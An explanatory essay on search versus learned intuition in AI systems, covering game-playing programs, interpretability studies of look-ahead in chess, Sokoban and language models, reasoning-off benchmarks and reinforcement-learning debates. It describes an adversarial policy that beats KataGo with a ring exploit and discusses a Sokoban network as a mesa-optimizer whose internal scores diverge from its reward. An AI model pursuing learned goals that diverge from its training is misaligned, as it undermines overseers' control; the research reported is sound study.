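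In poker, the right bet with a strong hand depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak one, so opponents can exploit even a small imbalance. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, worked out a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of each hand while the hand was in progress. In Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which enemy piece is which, DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 without search. Ataraxos, a 2025 system that does search during play, decisively beat one of the best human players. The two systems were also trained differently, so search may explain only part of the improvement.

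A task's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs search. That seems to depend more on how well practice covers the situations that come up and how exact the answer has to be.

### When search inherits the network's mistakes

Search can also fail to correct a bad intuition. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to ordinary amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring around a group of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human players learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

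More search made KataGo harder to beat in this way, but even with 10 million positions per move it still lost most of the games. This is because the search can't play every line to the end, so it relies on the value network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of those positions, the search result contains the same error. The search corrects the error only if it goes deep enough to reach positions where the stones are captured, and the policy network rarely steers the search toward them. Training KataGo against the attack helped, but attackers found new versions that worked.

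These losses also show that a single Elo rating for each player can't describe every matchup. A weak amateur can beat the adversarial program, which beats KataGo, which would easily beat the amateur.

A search can also fail because it never evaluates an action that would work. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated tasks such as moving through a doorway to a target or pushing a block into place. Its planner uses a world model, a network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions. The planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new ones near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

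To test whether better predictions would improve such a planner, Gao and colleagues replaced its world model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was correct. Success fell slightly in the doorway task, from 87.7% to 85.5%, and rose in the block task, from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 86 of 87 failed doorway attempts and 127 of 139 failed block attempts, none of the candidate sequences would have reached the goal either time the researchers checked, so the failures had little to do with misjudging the options.

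They then added an "intuition model", trained on demonstrations to recognise which actions suit a given start and goal. The new planner finds the most similar situation among 3,000 stored demonstrations and starts its search near the actions used there. It ranks candidates partly by the intuition model's estimate of how promising they are. Success rose to 99.2% in the doorway task and 94.7% in the block task, with the same imperfect world model and the same number of samples as before.

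A simplified calculation shows why starting in the right place matters so much. The planner considers 9,000 sequences. If they were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance of working, they would include a working one less than 1% of the time. If intuition raised each sequence's chance to one in a thousand, they would almost always include one. Better predictions wouldn't change either figure, because they affect only how the planner judges the sequences it has.

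In Yudkowsky's picture of a dangerous planner, more computing power makes the search find an unwelcome plan. In these tasks, intuition about where to search helped far more than perfect foresight. But in a third task, aligning a T-shaped block, intuition added only 2.8 percentage points. In a fourth, moving a jointed arm, an automatic check flagged the intuition model as unreliable and switched it off. The intuition came entirely from demonstrations of the same tasks, so it's unclear how much it would help a planner on a problem nobody has demonstrated.

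## Whether trained networks plan inside a single pass

Strong play without a search program is evidence for learned intuition only if the network isn't searching inside its activations. Since 2024, researchers have looked for such search inside several trained networks. They found short-range look-ahead, mixed with a lot of pattern recognition, in a chess network and some language models, and clear planning in networks that play a puzzle game.

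### Probing and patching

Most of this work uses two tools. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind takes a list of activations $h$, has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and picks

$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_k\; w_k^{\top}h$$

If a probe can predict a chess network's move after next from the activations behind its present move, those activations contain information about the later move. But the network might not use that information. The probe might also be computing the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

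*Patching* tests for cause. Researchers run the network on a slightly altered position and record its activations. They then run it on the original position, replace a small part of the activations with the recorded ones, and let the pass continue. If the network's output changes a lot, that part carried information the network was using. A common measure is the fall in the log odds of the correct move,

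$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

where $p$ is the move's probability before the replacement and $p'$ its probability afterwards. A blunter method, called ablation, sets activations or connections to zero.

These tools can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a network represents a future move, possibly without using it. A stronger claim is that the network follows one line of play, and the expected continuation affects its choice of the present move. The strongest is that it compares many lines and chooses by where they lead, as explicit search requires.

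### Look-ahead in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero. The network has separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, much as a language model has for each word. In one of the paper's puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, although nothing is on h4 yet.

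The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller version of the network could solve, because simple cues might be enough to solve them, and puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they wouldn't know which line to look for. That left about 22,500. They also used the smaller network to choose the altered positions for patching. They looked for small changes, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on the full network's move and little effect on the smaller network's.

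The landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the first move's landing square from this comparison because both were bound to matter.

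The team also found a route by which the information travels. Networks of this type move information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. One late head, L12H12, often carries information from the later move's landing square back to that of the immediate move. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. With a reduction of that size, a probability of 50% would fall to 18% or lower. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads have weights that match how knights, bishops or rooks move. When the team blocked the heads for the relevant type of piece from reading the square where that piece was going to land, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines.

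Finally, they trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It estimates the probability that the player's next move will land on square $y$, given the landing square $t_1$ of the immediate move:

$$\Pr(y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations for the two squares. The parameters $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned during training, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

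Together, these results are good evidence that the network follows a line of play, at least in some positions. However, the puzzles are a narrow sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Erik Jenner told Daniel Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) that the effects were often large but that some puzzles showed none. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that this often makes no difference because simpler cues already determine the move.

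### Calculation or patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post about the paper argued that pattern recognition could explain all of this. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It might also have learned exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back and block the check. The network needs information about h4 to apply this pattern, so patching h4 would disrupt the pattern just as it would disrupt a calculation. However, a network that calculates could find the bishop's defence even if no such defence had appeared in training, whereas one that had only learned the pattern would miss it.

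The same sceptic later tried the network on composed chess problems, which are meant to defeat obvious moves and look unlike positions from real games. In 1,895 problems with a single winning first move, the network found it slightly more than half the time. Its estimate of White's winning chances averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% for those it missed. The estimate should have been close to 100% if the network had solved the problems by finding the checkmate. When White was far enough behind in pieces, the estimate dropped to zero even if the network had picked the winning move. The sceptic concluded that calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's success, though a mixture of calculation and patterns remained possible.

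Jenner replied that the problems were so hard that the network probably got many of the first moves right by luck, because they looked natural. Partly to avoid this, Jenner's team had discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. But Jenner accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner mainly disputed that there is a sharp boundary between patterns and general procedures. A pattern tied to particular squares can generalise to the mirror image, then to other pieces, then to other kinds of threat, until it is close to a general procedure. Leela's network would be somewhere in the middle of that spectrum.

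The low estimates are good evidence that the network often finds a winning move without working out the win. They are weaker evidence about Jenner's puzzles, which the network is more likely to work out. For AI risk, the important question in this dispute is whether the mechanism works on combinations that training never covered, and neither study tested that directly.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The tests Jenner's team had used gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was apparently working. But the final layers favour safe moves, and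 87% of these puzzles called for a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of them.

Unlike AlphaZero's search, the look-ahead in Leela's network doesn't always determine the move. Someone who found a planning mechanism inside a network would still need to check how much it controls the network's behaviour.

### How much search fits in fifteen layers

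Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for moves further ahead in the same network. Cruz found information about the seventh move, counting both sides' moves from the one the network has to choose. The seventh move is the player's own fourth. The signal was weak at that distance, but stronger than in a network with random weights. The results also depended heavily on the position. The fifth move's landing square mattered a lot in some puzzles and hardly at all in others, depending on which moves shared a square. Head L12H12 was most important when checkmate was near, while a different head mattered more in other positions.

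Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly equal probability to two first moves. Disrupting the landing square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. Jenner described a similar unpublished experiment to Filan, on a few positions with two routes to checkmate. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the researchers disrupted one route, and fell only when they disrupted both. We would expect this if the network compared the two lines. But two lines are a very small search, and Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

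The number of layers limits how large such a search could be. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a move, a reply and a second move can combine in

$$30^3=27{,}000$$

ways. The network has 15 layers, and each can build only on the results of earlier ones. If it examined one line per layer, it would get through 15. Even if each of its 360 attention heads could handle a whole line, they would cover about 1% of the total. Five moves ahead, there are 24.3 million lines.

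However, a layer can do many computations in parallel. Each layer of Leela's network outputs 768 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 49,152 numbers. That is fewer than two for each of the 27,000 lines, far too few to describe the resulting positions. But if learned intuition narrowed the choice to three moves at each turn, only 27 lines would remain, and 49,152 numbers could easily be enough for those.

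A network can also share work between lines. An empty grid of 8 by 8 squares has 3,432 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one if diagonal moves aren't allowed. A network can find one without examining them separately, by marking the squares next to the start, then their neighbours, and so on, until it reaches the far corner after 14 steps. Chess is harder to split up like this, because each move changes what the other pieces can do. The depth limit therefore rules out a search like Stockfish's in a single pass, but not a narrow search guided by intuition, or a much wider one in problems where the lines have a lot in common.

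It is less clear how well networks use their depth. A commenter on Jenner's post noted that the gains from adding layers to Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks seemed to level off at around eight layers, which might mean that it is hard to train networks to use extra layers for deeper look-ahead. In Leela's network, by contrast, the last few layers seem crucial. Sandmann and colleagues rated the moves it would choose after 12 of its 15 layers at 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network. Part of that gap may arise only because the earlier layers store their results in a form that the output stage can't use.

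### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from reward, without a planning program or a built-in model of the game. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activations back into itself. Before each action, it runs three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation, and it keeps the results for the next action. Keeping them loosens the depth limit, because the network can continue the same plan over several steps.

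Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and then a longer one replaced it because the short one was blocked. The researchers also made the agent wait for five steps before acting, which gave it another 45 layers of computation. During the wait, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later moves.

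To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the team built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They then added the probes' weights to the activations so that the network represented the long route as its plan. When they changed the last layer's activations, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 28% and 4% of cases, respectively.

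*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the algorithm in a similar network by reading its weights. Some activations mean roughly "a box on this square will go right", and learned weights extend these routes one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can take over. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The team then made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large, which helped the network maintain longer routes. With this change, it solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10. This would be very hard to explain if the network had only memorised patterns.

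Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. Its internal scores differ slightly from the reward it was trained on. The reward included a small penalty for every step, but the scores don't depend on a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. The mismatch is harmless, and the network's aim doesn't extend beyond the level it is playing. But the network shows that training can produce an internal search and a way of scoring plans that nobody programmed.

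Sokoban is an unusually favourable case, because these networks have a set of activations for each square of the grid and can extend routes much as in the grid-crossing example. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent one that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela's network contains a search that someone could redirect to a different goal, and expects any search it does to be specific to chess.

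### Rhymes chosen in advance

Most of the evidence on planning in language models concerns rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given a line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activations for "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the model had been writing towards a word it had already selected. But the study covered only a few examples, in a model that outsiders can't inspect.

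Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that finding a future word in a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the next few numbers from the activations of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting requires no plan. They therefore require that the word's representation cause the model both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

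They tested this on five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only if "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when that was correct. Switching off the activations for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that often got the article wrong. So the largest model planned one word ahead.

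Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' internal representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new words leading up to the rhyme fit the new sound no better than the original words did. These models mostly seem to write the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound near the end of that line.

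Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They too could switch the rhyme by changing activations at the end of the first line. That alone is weak evidence of planning, because the first line's last word determines the rhyme sound, so changing its representation could change the rhyme even without planning. In a more informative test, they removed the first line and the last word of the model's second line, then asked the model to complete the second line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

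Other studies find planning in some models and tasks but not in others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, improvises the poem that Haiku planned. On programming tasks, it switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examined 8,640 lines of verse from small open models and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break, where Haiku's had appeared. These models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Haiku, which might explain the difference, but the method may also have missed a plan. Maar and colleagues found that changing activations at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of model, while changing them at the last word before the break worked in all sizes. *Where's the Plan?*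 (2026) found that a model can contain information about a future word without any place where changing that information changes the outcome. Whether such a place exists depends on the model's size and design.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", the text continues from "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model does continue from its own output, which may create more pressure to plan. If so, small pretrained models could be a poor guide to systems that have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

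A plan in a language model's activations can also last for many words, because later forward passes can use what earlier ones computed. But each layer can use only the results of lower layers, even for earlier words. Unless the model writes out intermediate steps, it therefore can't carry out a chain of steps longer than its number of layers, no matter how much text it has already processed.

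## How much programming and agentic skill depends on written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning can work through more steps than its layers allow in a single pass. One way to find out how much a model relies on explicit search is therefore to test it without written reasoning.

### What models can do without writing

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave models fairly easy competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately, without written reasoning. Each model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the figure for leading models had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that trend has held, the best models would manage about nine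 minutes by late 2026. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is probably more reliable than the number of minutes.

With written reasoning and tools, the same model had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, according to the evaluation group METR. That is more than 80 times its horizon on competition problems, but the two kinds of task are too different for the ratio to mean much.

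Unwritten reasoning can also happen outside the pass that produces the answer. In related tests, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the problems when the prompt included filler, such as a string of numbers, and 45% when it didn't. The filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, without adding layers.

A model can also do some of its reasoning in the wording of a short answer. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) prevented this in a benchmark of 4,000 items by having models signal each answer through the language in which they began their reply, so the first token had to be right. GPT-4.5 scored 74.7%, the highest of the 18 models tested.

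These tests don't show whether a model that writes out its reasoning had already solved the problem before it started writing. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to look for later parts of the reasoning in models' activations before the models had written them. It found that the models mostly planned only a short way ahead, without a precise plan for the whole solution. So on problems with several steps, much of the reasoning does seem to happen in the text.

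### Turning reasoning off

In the best-known comparison, a programming agent did about as well with its reasoning mode off as with it on. The test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and a model solves one by editing the code so that a set of tests passes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of them with its reasoning mode off and 80.6% when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

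Opus 4.5 did far worse without reasoning on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the model at 37.6% with reasoning and 7.8% without. Programming is surely not easier than these puzzles, so something other than difficulty must explain why the model could do without reasoning when programming.

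The most likely explanation is that the programming agent could still reason in writing. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noticed a model doing this on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Opus 4.5 lost very little there with its reasoning turned off, because it wrote its reasoning in its Python tool instead. It repeatedly wrote long comments in programs that printed something simple. An agent on SWE-bench can likewise reason in code comments, in its messages between tool calls, or in a file that it reads later.

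The agent can also replace prediction with trial and error by changing a line, running the tests, reading the error message and trying something else. This does part of the job of explicit search, since the agent keeps whichever change works, but it gets the results by running the code, while a planner would have to predict them. To remove every kind of planning, a researcher would have to forbid comments and test runs and allow only one attempt, and the task would no longer resemble ordinary programming. The SWE-bench comparison therefore shows that the agent doesn't need a separate reasoning stage, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the agent needs to plan. Trial and error is a good substitute for prediction only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

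Familiarity with the problems may also explain some of the result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, reports evidence that a substantial share of SWE-bench solutions depend on weak tests or on answers that leaked into the training data. Reasoning doesn't help a model that already remembers the fix. A model with its reasoning turned off also still has the weights of a model trained to reason, so it may have learned to produce directly what it once had to reason out, much as Leela's networks learned from games in which an earlier network searched.

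Figures for 2026 models are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. The software company MindStudio notes that OpenAI ran the model with an adapter and compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter apparently preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Using it is a fair way to test a product that works like this, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from a better model.

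Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. We would expect a higher score in roughly half the time if training had turned deliberation into habit, but we would also expect it if Astra wasted fewer clicks.

### Varying the planning itself

Another approach leaves the reasoning on and changes only whether the agent has to plan. *DEEPPLANNER* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web. The agent has to write a plan before its first search and can revise it later. The paper compares it with DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that reasons before each action but doesn't have to plan the whole task in advance. DeepResearcher scored an average of 63.4 over seven sets of questions, and the agent with a plan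 scored 64.4.

One point is a small gain, and it is doubtful that the plan caused it. DeepResearcher had trained on 8,000 questions with 16 attempts at each, while the planning agent trained on 3,072 questions with eight attempts at each, or about a fifth as many attempts in total. DeepResearcher's extra training may hide some of the benefit of planning. But the gains also didn't appear where a plan should help most, on questions that need several facts in sequence, such as where somebody's father was born. The score fell from 75.0 to 68.8 on one set of such questions, 2Wiki, and barely moved on another, HotpotQA. The largest gain, from 66.4 to 73.8, came on a set of questions that mostly don't need several steps.

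Fan and colleagues got more from training the agent to plan well than from requiring it to plan. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It averaged 0.78 in the planning stage and 0.32 elsewhere. So they made training adjust the model more strongly wherever it was uncertain, which was mostly in the plans. They also gave extra weight to the most efficient successful attempts on harder questions. Together these changes raised the score by 2.7 points to 67.1, while the requirement to plan had added one point at most. The agent's intuition about what to put in a plan seems to matter more than having a plan.

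They also retrained the finished agent under identical settings but without the planning stage. This is a cleaner comparison, but they describe only one question from it. The agent with the planning stage planned to identify a man's father and then find the father's birthplace, and it succeeded in two searches. The agent without that stage planned only the first step, switched to a different person with a similar name and gave the wrong answer.

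Agents can plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) varied how often language-model agents planned during long tasks, including Crafter, a simple survival game. Agents that planned before every action did worse than agents that planned occasionally, and never planning also limited what agents could do. An agent that keeps replanning can abandon a good plan halfway through, which is how DeepMind's chess network failed to win games it was winning. Paglieri and colleagues then trained agents to decide when to make a new plan, which worked better than always planning or never planning.

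### Search programs around coding agents

A search program outside the model can also compare the options. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) added tree search to programming agents. The program could return to an earlier state of the code and try another branch, guided by a language model's estimate of how promising each state was. Across five models, agents with the tree search solved 23% more issues than similar agents without it.

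Sampling several complete attempts is simpler and also helps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue, and 82.0% when a program collected several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests and had another model pick the best of the rest. This eliminated about a fifth of the remaining failures, which is useful but far less than the gain from search in Go.

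Part of the reason is that software is harder to score than Go. A Go program can play a line out to the end and check who won, but a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. Search needs a way to evaluate the options it considers, and models are often bad at recognizing their own mistakes. According to Chen and colleagues, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without external feedback on whether they were right.

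Chen and colleagues distinguish the *agent*, which is the model and the way it is prompted, from the *harness*, which is the set of programs that run its tools, store its notes and restart it after a failure. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They consider it one of the field's main open questions how much of this ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. We therefore can't infer from a finished product's score how much explicit search the model itself does.

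### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Written reasoning improved greatly once developers trained it with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training gave models new abilities or made them more likely to use solutions they could already find. The dispute is mostly about a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ solutions, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the number $c$ that are correct, and calculate

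$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, when k is large. Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, but its pass@k cannot exceed 80%. The starting model's pass@k exceeds 80% at 32 attempts and is practically 100% at 256.

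*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

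One objection is that a model can succeed by luck when $k$ is large. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for these models, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a solution as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found that reinforcement learning then kept its advantage at large $k$. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because guessing numbers doesn't produce code that passes a set of programming tests. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the starting models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems.

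Another objection to Yue and colleagues' result is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model did worst. So Yue and colleagues' result seems to hold for much of the early training, but it isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning.

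Task length also matters. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task with probability $0.5^{100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$, so it would not succeed in any feasible number of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task 37% of the time. The training has only made an existing option more likely at each step, yet the model can now do something that its earlier version effectively could not. Byrnes said that he would "maybe" be confused by a model that did things its pretrained version had almost no chance of producing. On long tasks, training could produce such a model by strengthening ordinary habits.

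### Long tasks without search

The same arithmetic undermines the idea that an agent must be searching if it can complete a long task. If a task has $n$ steps and an agent gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

Raising an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. If $p$ is the reliability per step, the agent completes half of the tasks that are $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps long, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An agent could therefore handle tasks ten times as long just by making a tenth as many mistakes per step, without looking further ahead.

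The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but real agents often recover. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes, the chance that a step causes lasting damage falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step and repairs nine mistakes in ten does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable and repairs none. Agents can also recover without search, just as a programmer who sees a familiar error message often knows the fix immediately.

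If mistakes are not independent, an agent can complete either more or fewer long tasks than its average reliability would suggest. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks. But one mistake can also make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. The models still became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason in writing did not, and they could carry out far more steps at a time.

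Since the models in that experiment already had the right plan, the result suggests that written reasoning helps models keep track of where they are and stay accurate, as well as compare plans. A model can therefore depend heavily on written reasoning without depending heavily on search.

If a task has one very hard step, and an agent finds the key idea for it once in a million attempts, the agent's chance of success is at most one in a million, however reliable it is at everything else. Learned intuition has the advantage on long tasks made of familiar steps, but search should have it when a task depends on an idea nobody has had.

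### New mathematics and ordinary research

The Navier–Stokes problem seemed to be a task of that kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. Its agents found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, driven by an outside force that stays smooth.

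OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that fluids always behave well and others the opposite. Staff also encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches. About 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used the company's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

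The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, enough to fill roughly a million books. Much of this search happened outside any single model. It resembled AlphaZero's search in some ways, since the ideas came from learned intuition and most of the effort went to whatever looked promising, but here people helped direct the search.

The agents also had a very good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a method by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions that reach infinite speed by combining an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough for the prize's conditions. The AI system completed the remaining step by finding a way to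 make the combined force smooth.

People may also have helped narrow the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using several companies' models. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI began to concentrate on outside forces after hearing of the pair's work. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release. It also says that it gave every version of the problem to some group of agents. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable hint about where to look, though they would still have had to find the proof.

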